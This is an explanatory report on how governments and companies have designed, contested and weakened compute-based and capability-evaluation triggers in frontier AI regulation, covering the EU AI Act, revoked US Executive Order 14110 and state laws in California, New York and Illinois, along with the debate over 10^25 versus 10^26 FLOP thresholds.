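# Industry and government resistance to compute-based and evaluation-based triggers in AI regulation

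## What compute and evaluation triggers are

In AI regulation, a trigger is a rule that attaches a stated consequence to a stated measurement. For example, a rule might require a company to publish a safety plan if it trains a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained a trigger based on computing power, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, calls the first living example of such a rule. The European Union adopted one in its AI Act in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have since enacted their own. These measures concern a small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train general-purpose models at or near the highest current level of capability. The state laws call these companies frontier developers.

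Companies have lobbied against the rules, and governments have repealed them, softened them or declined to adopt them. Much of the argument is about how the rules are designed. A person who objects to "thresholds" may object to the choice of measurement, the number itself, or what happens once a model passes it.

### How a trigger works

A trigger specifies what is measured, the threshold, who does the measuring, and what happens when the threshold is reached. In New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), the threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations used to train a model. The developer counts the operations, and the law applies once the count reaches the threshold. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the developer to publish a report with each new model and tell a state office about critical safety incidents within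 72 hours. A second threshold, $500 million in annual revenue, identifies "large" frontier developers, which have heavier duties.

This is a scope trigger, which determines who or what a law covers. A developer that passes 10^26 operations may still release its model in New York immediately if it has made the required filings. An action trigger requires or permits a specific step, such as delaying or blocking a release. Anthropic has drafted one for Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays an October 2026 report by Politico, independent evaluators would assess a company's models and alert the Department of Commerce within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk of a listed kind. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. The draft uses a harm threshold, which is the amount of expected or actual harm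 at which a legal duty or power begins. The threshold is more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

The two rules also differ in how much discretion they leave. New York's duties apply automatically, without any official having to find that the model is dangerous. Under the Anthropic draft, the consequence follows only if evaluators judge a risk imminent, officials choose to go to court, and a judge agrees.

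Europe's AI Act combines both kinds of trigger. Article 51, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, classifies a general-purpose model as a "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", and the Act presumes a model has them once its training passes 10^25 operations. The company can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* lists the factors the Commission must weigh, including the model's size and the quality or size of its training data.

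### FLOP and training compute

These laws usually measure compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores as a string of digits and an exponent. The American texts also count operations on whole numbers. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with the speed of a chip, which engineers give in FLOP per second. Pistillo and colleagues compare training compute to the distance a car has covered, which would make the chip's rating the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 processor, rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 of these processors running at full rated speed, which real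 training runs do not sustain.

Developers can also estimate the total from the design of the model, before any chip has run. The usual formula is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numerical values that make up a model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 comes from the way training works. For each token the model first makes a prediction, and in doing so it multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. The training software then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and that takes about four more. The formula is an approximation, and for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N counts just the parameters in use.

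Meta published both figures for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in its release of July 2024: 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is then

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The model's training compute is nearly four times the EU threshold, so the model is presumed to pose systemic risk under EU law. The same compute is only a little over a third of the threshold used in California, New York and Illinois, so the model falls outside those states' frontier laws.

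Laws that use compute triggers must also define what counts as training. After the main run, developers keep adjusting a model through fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Heim and Koessler would exclude this later work, partly because downstream companies repeat it many times on the same model, and partly because it was small when they wrote, usually about 1 percent of the main run and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. Legislators chose to include it: Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that California counts all subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, and the New York and Illinois texts have nearly the same wording. The choice can determine whether a law applies to a model just under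 a threshold, but it makes no difference for Llama, since another 14 percent would bring it to 4.3 × 10^25, still between the two thresholds.

What a compute threshold covers depends on the date as well as on how compute is counted. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, a pace that would close the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds in about twenty months. A recital of the AI Act (an explanatory passage at the head of the Act), reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's site, calls for adjusting the European threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and Article 51 empowers the Commission to do so. The Commission has also set a much lower threshold for a different purpose. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes 10^23 FLOP as an indicator of whether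 a model is general-purpose at all, though models above or below it can be exceptions.

Compute appeals to lawmakers because a company can estimate it before training starts and an outside party, such as the firm that rents out the chips, can check it. New York's definition covers a developer that only "intends to use" enough compute. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter, but they would generally leave the final choice of safeguards to closer tests because compute is a crude proxy for danger. Other researchers criticize compute thresholds much more strongly on the same grounds.

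### Capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a more direct attempt to find out whether a model can do something, or help a person do something, that could cause large-scale harm. One example is Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark that Stanford University researchers released in 2024. It consists of 40 tasks from capture-the-flag competitions, in which human hackers attack deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden string of text, the flag. An evaluator gives the model a task description and an isolated computer on which it can run commands. The model inspects the software, tries an attack, reads the result and tries again until it submits the right flag or reaches its step limit. The score is the share of tasks solved. The fastest human team's time on each task gives a rough measure of its difficulty.

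A score like this becomes an evaluation trigger only when someone adds a threshold and a required response. Suppose a company promised to keep any model able to solve 30 of the 40 tasks off the market until engineers had built safeguards against criminal use. That would be an action trigger, but nothing in Cybench supports choosing 30 over 20 or 38. The company would have to judge how much hacking skill is too much. The evaluator also needs a model to test, so the trigger can apply only once training has produced one. That is why Heim and Koessler consider capability evaluations unsuitable, at least for now, as the first filter.

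Companies make promises of this sort in safety frameworks, published policies that state which capabilities call for which safeguards. The state laws build on these frameworks. New York's law uses compute to determine which developers it covers, then relies on evaluation triggers that the developers write themselves. A large frontier developer must write a framework, define in it the "thresholds" at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and apply safeguards according to the results of its assessments. The company chooses the tests and the numbers, but the attorney general can seek a penalty if it fails to comply with its own framework.

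Article 51 of the AI Act places a model in the systemic-risk class based on its capabilities, which regulators are to evaluate with technical tools and benchmarks. The training-compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations serves as a proxy for that evaluation.

### The main regimes

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, and Ansari's survey *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the Act's compute threshold as in force. Of the three state laws, only California's Senate Bill 53 had taken effect by late 2026. According to National Law Review, it took effect on January 1, 2026, with some provisions starting a year later.

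New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois came third, in July 2026, with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315), which closely follows New York's wording and adds a yearly independent audit. Many of the Illinois act's duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

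| Regime | Quantity | Line | What follows | Status in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute (or designation by the Commission) | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity | In force | Heim and Koessler; Ansari |
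| US Executive Order 14110 | Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | The company had to notify the government of training, report its security measures and share the results of safety tests | Revoked January 2025 | Heim and Koessler; Pistillo and colleagues |
| California SB 53 | Training compute; annual revenue | More than 10^26 operations; more than $500 million for the heavier duties | Reports on new models and on safety incidents. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 | Orrick; National Law Review |
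| New York RAISE Act | Training compute; annual revenue | Same as California | Similar duties, plus a disclosure statement that large developers file with the state | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | New York State Senate; Wiley |
| Illinois SB 315 | Training compute; annual revenue | Same as California | Similar duties, plus a disclosure statement and a yearly independent audit for large developers | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 | Illinois General Assembly; Greenberg Traurig |
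| Company safety frameworks | Results of the company's own tests and assessments | Capability levels that the company defines | Stronger safeguards, or a delay to training or release | Voluntary in origin; California requires them of large developers, and New York and Illinois will | New York State Senate |

Crossing a threshold holds back a release only in the last row. The laws use compute to decide who must report, test and plan. The penalties for breaching those duties are modest in New York and Illinois, which both cap them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that has just passed $500 million, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

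Congress has passed no equivalent statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 House bill, would cover developers above the same 10^26 threshold. One of the bill's two sponsors was still rewriting it in November.

### What counts as resistance

Resistance is anything a company or government does that makes a trigger less likely to take effect or less burdensome to cross. Open opposition is the easiest form to recognise. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to House Bill 286, which contained a 10^26 compute threshold, and considered the bill "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had passed a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate.

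Other forms of resistance change a rule without repealing it. A legislature can raise the threshold or narrow the group of developers above it, as New York did when it amended the RAISE Act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that lawmakers replaced a compute-based test for "large" developers with a revenue test and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The amendment also delayed the act's effective date from March 2026, ninety days after it became law, to January 2027.

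Non-enforcement is harder to see because it involves no action and leaves the law's text unchanged. New York and Illinois both bar private lawsuits over violations and leave the main civil penalties to the attorney general, so much of either law can go unenforced if the attorney general brings no cases. The last form is the voluntary substitute, where a company or an administration offers a pledge in place of a binding rule. A pledge may contain the same numerical threshold as a statute, but no court can enforce it unless a legislature has given it legal force, as New York's has for safety frameworks.

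None of this depends on motive, and a change that weakens a trigger may still be right. Heim and Koessler would raise a compute line if models above it turned out to pose little risk. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, describe thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advise lawmakers to plan for revising the numbers or replacing the metrics. Companies and governments also don't divide neatly into supporters and opponents. Anthropic's draft bill would create a federal power to stop a release, a power that no law in the table ties to a number. According to CNA, the bill would also override certain state laws, such as California's, and forbid every federal agency except Commerce from suspending a model.

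## The objection that training compute is a poor measure of danger

Lawmakers use compute thresholds, which count the arithmetic operations used in training, as a proxy for potential harm. The argument for doing so is that training a model with more compute, data and parameters lowers its loss, the amount of error in its predictions. Models with lower loss tend to succeed at more real tasks, such as writing working software, and a more capable model can give a criminal more help or do more damage if it malfunctions.

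Pistillo and colleagues find the early part of this argument better supported than the rest. Researchers have found a smooth relationship between compute and loss, known as a scaling law, but capabilities increase less smoothly with compute. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the scoring, because a test that accepts only exact answers gives a model no credit for getting closer. Pistillo and colleagues reply that exactness is often what matters. Harm is even harder to predict, because it also depends on how many people want to cause it and how well society can withstand an attack.

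### The critique of 2024

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) asked whether bigger models are always better and whether a model's risks change at some particular amount of compute. Ansari summarises her as arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable and does not always run in the same direction, and that thresholds leave out the capability that comes from how people use a model. Hooker also warned that fixed thresholds could soon be obsolete. She led the research laboratory of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, at the time. Cohere published *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer for policymakers, the same month as her paper, and it cited growing evidence that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. Heim and Koessler granted that Hooker had raised relevant problems but thought she had misdescribed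 the existing rules, which use compute mostly to decide who must report and test.

Two months later, on September 29, 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed Senate Bill 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill to require safety testing of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. In his veto message, quoted in Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, he contrasted regulating by the cost and number of computations with evaluating a system's "actual risks regardless of these factors". He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so, and that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and so would apply strict standards even to basic uses of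 a large model. *Beyond FLOPs*, a critique of compute thresholds by the Cravath lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, quotes his fear of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good".

Newsom complained that the bill covered both too little and too much. A weak proxy can produce both errors, but the remedies conflict. Testing every model for its actual risks would catch more of the small dangerous ones but also burden many more harmless ones. Wiener had already made this point in a letter to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, quoted by SecurityWeek, in which he called the threshold "a clear way to exclude from safety testing requirements many models".

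After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose final report in June 2025 became the basis for Senate Bill 53, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). He signed that bill, which kept the 10^26 threshold, exactly a year after the veto. The committee's analysis describes the new bill as "very light-touch" and much narrower than the old one, so he seems to have objected as much to the duties the threshold triggered as to the threshold itself.

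### Small and specialised models

Newsom was right that a model can be small and dangerous. A model trained only on genetic or protein sequences uses far less compute than a general chatbot, but it might still help someone design a harmful organism. General-purpose models below the threshold can also be a concern. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose latest models at the time fell below California's threshold.

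Governments have responded with lower thresholds for particular fields. Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general one. The US Treasury's rule on American investment in Chinese technology, in effect since January 2025, prohibits certain deals involving AI systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and lowers the limit to 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological. These thresholds help only with dangers that officials have already thought of. Heim and Koessler would leave part of the remaining risk to laws that don't deal with general-purpose models. Colorado's AI act of 2024, for example, applies regardless of compute to systems that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans or housing. But it was written to prevent unfair decisions and does little about pathogens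 or hacking.

California's current law still does not cover the models Newsom had in mind. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn explain that it applies only to models trained on broad data and designed for general use, so a specialised biological model is exempt whatever its size. The legislature acknowledged in the act that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed".

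### Efficiency gains

Engineers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. Google DeepMind's Griffin, one of several examples in *Beyond FLOPs*, performed about as well as standard language models after training on less than a sixth as much text. For models of the same size, training compute is roughly proportional to the amount of text (C ≈ 6ND), so Griffin would also need less than a sixth of the compute.

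The effect on a fixed threshold is easy to calculate. If a capability needs C₀ operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years it needs

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

and the time for the requirement to fall tenfold is

T = log 10 / log g.

For a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, this gives:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Needed after 1 year | Needed after 2 years | Needed after 3 years | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
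|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (doubling every 9 months) | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.5 years |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |

Only the top row comes from a published estimate, now several years old, which Pistillo and colleagues cite for both image classifiers and language models. The other rows are assumptions, and the true rate could be outside the range of the table. Outsiders can't calculate the rate for the newest models because companies rarely disclose how much compute they used. An average rate of improvement in predicting text also may not apply to a particular dangerous skill, such as finding flaws in software. The rate may also be rising. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that recent progress owed much to better algorithms and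 could speed up as AI systems take on more of the research, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

Regulators could revise the threshold periodically, but Heim and Koessler point out that it isn't clear in which direction. Suppose that the largest run today uses exactly 10^26 FLOP, that the largest runs grow fourfold a year and that efficiency improves threefold a year. Two years from now the largest run would use 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, and a model as capable as today's best would need only 1.1 × 10^25. A threshold left at 10^26 would cover the newest models but miss new models that match today's best with less compute. A government that wants early warning of new dangers might leave it there, or even raise it to spare companies whose models have turned out to be harmless. It would have to lower the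 threshold to keep track of a known danger as it spreads to more developers.

Legislators could instead write a definition that adjusts as training becomes more efficient. An early version of SB 1047 covered models trained with 10^26 operations and also any model that its developer expected to be about as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The second clause would have adjusted for efficiency, but a developer couldn't have told from a count of operations whether the law applied, and would have had to predict what its model could do before training it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that lawmakers dropped that clause and added the $100 million cost test, a change he thought severely weakened the bill.

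A threshold that misses old capabilities can still serve as an early warning if new ones appear first in the largest training runs. Transformer's article, published the month after Newsom's veto, relied on this assumption, and at the time the best language models had consistently been those with the most training compute. McCandlish's statement of December 2026 casts doubt on the assumption. He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, some far less, and that these included models that advanced the frontier. If that is correct, the American threshold has already missed some new capabilities when they first appeared.

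The claim should be treated with some caution because it is Anthropic's own and is qualified by the word "most". In a LessWrong discussion begun by backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov noted that the claim is consistent with Anthropic's largest models using more than 10^26. Those models would still be covered. Anthropic also has a policy to promote, a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, which it has recommended since June 2026. McCandlish said the lower threshold might newly cover more of Anthropic's models than its competitors', because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. This statement is somewhat more believable because it goes against the company's interest, though it is also a boast about efficiency.

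The disclosure is better evidence that the 10^26 threshold is too high than that compute is a useless measure. A threshold of 10^25 would cover many of the models that the current one misses. If efficiency triples each year, though, the same problem would return in about two years.

### Computation at the time of use

A model also uses compute during what engineers call inference, when it answers a question. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, developers have built models that work through a problem at length before answering, and these often perform better with more time. Developers can also have a model try a problem repeatedly, or connect it to software that provides tools and a memory. None of this changes the amount of compute counted as training. Ansari found that the EU's threshold and those in the revoked American order and Britain's emerging framework all leave out inference,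 and considers it false that training compute determines capability at the frontier.

A simple calculation shows how much repetition can matter. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of at least one success in 50 tries. Where a right answer is easy to recognise, as with a computer program that either works or crashes, someone who can pay for 50 tries in effect has a much more capable model. But if the model succeeds only 0.01 percent of the time, 50 tries raise the chance of success to just half a percent. Training largely determines the success rate on a single try, so training compute still helps predict what heavy use can achieve.

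Transformer suggests counting inference compute too, but deciding which inference to count is difficult. As Pistillo and colleagues note, a popular model's total inference compute can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude, but that total mostly reflects how many people use the model. Compute per problem would be closer to what critics have in mind. However, users largely choose it after release, when a regulator relying on the training threshold has already decided whether the law covers the model. Evaluators can partly address this by giving a model plenty of time and many attempts during testing, though the developer would still need some earlier reason to commission the test.

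### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation

Heim and Koessler give another reason to count only the main training run, known as pre-training. Scaling laws describe how performance depends on pre-training compute, and researchers have no comparable evidence for a total that includes later stages. But they also report that improvements after pre-training can raise a model's capabilities as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. At the time they wrote, these improvements required little additional compute. Fine-tuning that adds 14 percent to the compute of a model trained at 10^25 FLOP raises the count to only 1.14 × 10^25, while the model might perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 or even 2 × 10^26. Counting the extra operations, as the state laws do, therefore does very little to correct the underestimate of the model's capabilities.

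A dispute over a related measure, pre-training loss, provides more recent evidence. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss and not cross each limit until they could monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic as its chief science officer that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. According to his figures, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 and o3 had 0.902, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet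 likewise rose from 130 to 140 with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137, so a limit based on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3.

Kaplan was criticising a limit on loss, but his figures also weaken the case for any compute count that stops at pre-training, including the one that Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024. They are less useful for judging the state laws, which count reinforcement learning, because they don't show how much compute that stage took. McCandlish's figure is more directly relevant to those laws because, according to backslashN, he clarified that it includes the later stages.

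Distillation makes it harder to decide which compute to count. A developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, and the new model can acquire much of the older one's ability for a small fraction of the compute. Counting only the new model's own training leaves out most of the compute behind its abilities. A recital of the EU's AI Act includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data. New York's RAISE Act, as the governor signed it in December 2025, applied to models distilled from a covered model, a case that California's law doesn't address. SB 1047 dealt with fine-tuning. A covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have become a new covered model, and one fine-tuned with less would have been a "derivative" of the original. Downstream companies could therefore have classified their models without recounting the original training compute.

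Heim and Koessler think the exact method of counting training compute matters less than it seems to. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a 14 percent difference in the count equals about five weeks of growth. This is a fair answer to disagreements about which operations to include, but it doesn't address distillation, in which a model gets its ability from another model that someone else may have trained.

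### Developers report the count themselves

The company that trains a model also counts the operations used, and there is no standard method for doing so. Heim and Koessler recommend guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, which would make the counts comparable, but companies would still do the counting. Companies usually keep the totals secret for competitive reasons, as McCandlish acknowledged when he gave Anthropic's figure.

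Outsiders' estimates of training compute have been unreliable. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment reported outside analysts' estimates that only a few models, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, exceeded 10^26 FLOP. It expected the other major laboratories to cross that level soon. Fourteen months later Anthropic said that most of its new models had not. In the same week David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, argued against a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, partly because of the cost to smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) compared that threshold with about 10^27 FLOP for leading models, about ten times the level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under. Both figures could be right if they refer to different models, but neither the public nor a legislator choosing a threshold can check.

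Transformer doubts that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught. That argument addresses fraud, but a company is more likely to choose a convenient reading of an unclear definition, which would matter most when its compute total fell near the threshold. Heim and Koessler rely on cloud providers to confirm the total. When a developer trains on its own chips, no cloud provider has that record, so someone must inspect the developer's own records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent auditors with access to confidential information, including how a company allocates its compute. Of the four levels of assurance it describes, the lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company provides. The two highest, which include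 the level at which auditors could rule out serious deception, are not yet feasible.

The fact that companies report their own training compute is a weak argument for replacing it with another measure. Companies that run their own capability tests also report the results themselves, and they have many more choices to make, such as which tasks to include and how long to let the model work. An auditor can check a reported count of operations against the chips, electricity and running time used.

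### Whether compute can still serve as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, like Pistillo and colleagues, accept most of these criticisms and defend compute only as a first filter that picks out models for closer tests. Such a filter must be available early, cheap to obtain and hard to dispute, and compute meets all three requirements. Because large training runs are expensive, a high threshold also exempts small companies and universities. Heim and Koessler would let compute alone trigger some precautions, provided that regulators can lift them if they prove unnecessary. They add that a compute threshold is difficult to evade, since using less compute generally produces a less capable model.

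The plan answers half of the critics' case well. If a large, harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer has to file some reports and run some tests, and the results can then clear the model. Newsom's worry about burdening harmless systems therefore has much less force against a filter than against a law that restricts models by size. The other half of the case is more serious, because a dangerous model below the threshold is never examined more closely, even when the threshold is only a first filter. Small specialised models, efficiency gains, heavy inference and distillation all produce errors of this kind.

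Regulators can reduce these errors by setting a lower threshold with light initial duties, so that more models are reviewed and those covered by mistake face little burden. They can also keep the power to cover particular models below the threshold, as the European Commission can. The American state laws have light duties but a high threshold, and California's law does not cover models below it unless the legislature acts again.

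The critics' alternatives are harder to use as triggers. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn themselves want a clear rule, because they think a test with many qualitative parts would create uncertainty and discourage innovation. Counting users works only after release. Brundage and colleagues define frontier systems as those whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. This definition keeps pace with efficiency gains, but someone has to test a model to know whether it qualifies. Heim and Koessler consider "effective compute", which adjusts the count for better algorithms, a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure. Testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would catch small models that are dangerous, but Transformer argues that the expense would fall hardest on start-ups. Ansari, who rejects training compute as a complete basis for regulation, still regards thresholds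 as a useful first screen.

The critics have a strong case against using compute as the sole measure of risk, which its main defenders also oppose. They have also shown that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP misses important models. Most of their arguments would not apply to a lower threshold with a power to add exceptions, at least until efficiency gains made that number obsolete too. California has to consider the question soon, because its Department of Technology must assess by January 1, 2027 whether the definition of a frontier model still fits the technology.

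## Who falls above the line, and the competitive stakes

A company's attitude to a compute threshold depends partly on which side of it the company and its rivals fall. If legislators raise or lower the threshold tenfold, different companies have to pay for the reports, audits and safety staff, even if the law's duties stay the same. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), observes that questions of definition and scope may seem small but have often been serious obstacles to legislation.

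### Fixed costs and raising rivals' costs

Much of the cost of complying with a frontier AI law is fixed. A company needs people to write a safety framework, run evaluations and answer auditors whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million. If this work cost $20 million a year, to take an illustrative figure, a company with 100 million subscribers would pay 20 cents per subscriber, while a rival with 2 million would pay $10.

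The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in "Raising Rivals' Costs" (1983) why a large firm might welcome such an expense. A firm that cuts prices to drive out competitors loses money first and may never recover it, but a cost that burdens competitors can help it immediately. Even if its own costs rise too, the firm gains if the price it can charge rises by more than its average cost. In the example, suppose the smaller rival closes and the large company can then charge 50 cents more without losing subscribers. It takes in an extra $50 million, spends $20 million on compliance and ends up $30 million better off. A fixed cost helps a large firm mostly by closing rivals or discouraging new ones, because a company that has already paid it has little reason to charge each customer more.

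The argument works only if the law also covers the smaller rival. If legislators set the threshold between the two companies, the large one pays $20 million, the small one pays nothing, and the law helps the small one compete. California, New York and Illinois chose roughly this design. Their heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for which $20 million would be at most 4 percent of revenue.

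Even a high threshold leaves some competitive effects. A market leader could gain if its closest competitors were also above the threshold and compliance cost them more than it cost the leader. A company just below the threshold also has a reason to stay there, since the revenue from a larger training run would have to cover compliance as well as chips.

### The dispute over 10^25

David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, has accused Anthropic of seeking this kind of advantage. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article that takes his side, quotes his October 2025 charge that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry, or part of it, gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In August 2026 Sacks attacked a proposed body that would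 test models before release, calling it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where American drivers queue for licences. He predicted that the delays would let China win.

Sacks's criticism became more specific after Politico published Anthropic's draft federal bill on October 16, 2026. The next day he wrote on X that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. He objected to the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which he said on November 30 was about 100 times below the level of leading models. According to EconoTimes, he argued that small companies and independent developers would bear costs that better-funded laboratories could absorb more easily.

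Anthropic's own proposal would exempt most of the companies he described. Its *Advanced AI Framework*, released in June 2026, recommends covering a developer only if it develops models that need more than 10^25 FLOP and has either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research and development budget above $1 billion. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would therefore be exempt however much compute it used.

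The draft bill may contain the second condition, the revenue and spending test, but this is unconfirmed. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, attributes the test to the framework and does not list it among the bill's provisions. There is reason to expect it in the bill, because an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, that the bill represents the framework's proposals. Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, also thought the bill closely matched the framework, though he found it weaker, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. The bill could still define its scope differently from the framework.

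Sacks's objection depends heavily on whether the bill covers every developer above 10^25 FLOP or only those that also meet the financial test. If it covers every developer, he is right that it would reach start-ups, and more of them each year as computing gets cheaper. With the financial test, a start-up would have to grow very large before the duties applied, and "most of Silicon Valley" would greatly exaggerate the bill's reach. Some of the companies he has in mind already face a 10^25 threshold in Europe. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above that level regardless of revenue, so an American start-up that offers such a model there has duties whatever Congress does.

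Anthropic's most detailed public defence of the draft did not address the compute threshold. Within days of the leak, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, responded to what he called four main points of criticism: the overriding of state laws, the power to block a model, the harm threshold of $1 billion or 50 people, and whether Anthropic had updated its proposals after the summer's security incidents. Mowshowitz reproduces the statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The four criticisms came mostly from people who wanted a stronger bill. One of them, Shakeel Hashim, accused the company in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) of putting its business interests first. Sacks had made the same accusation, but he thought the draft protected Anthropic from competitors, while Hashim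 thought it protected Anthropic from the government.

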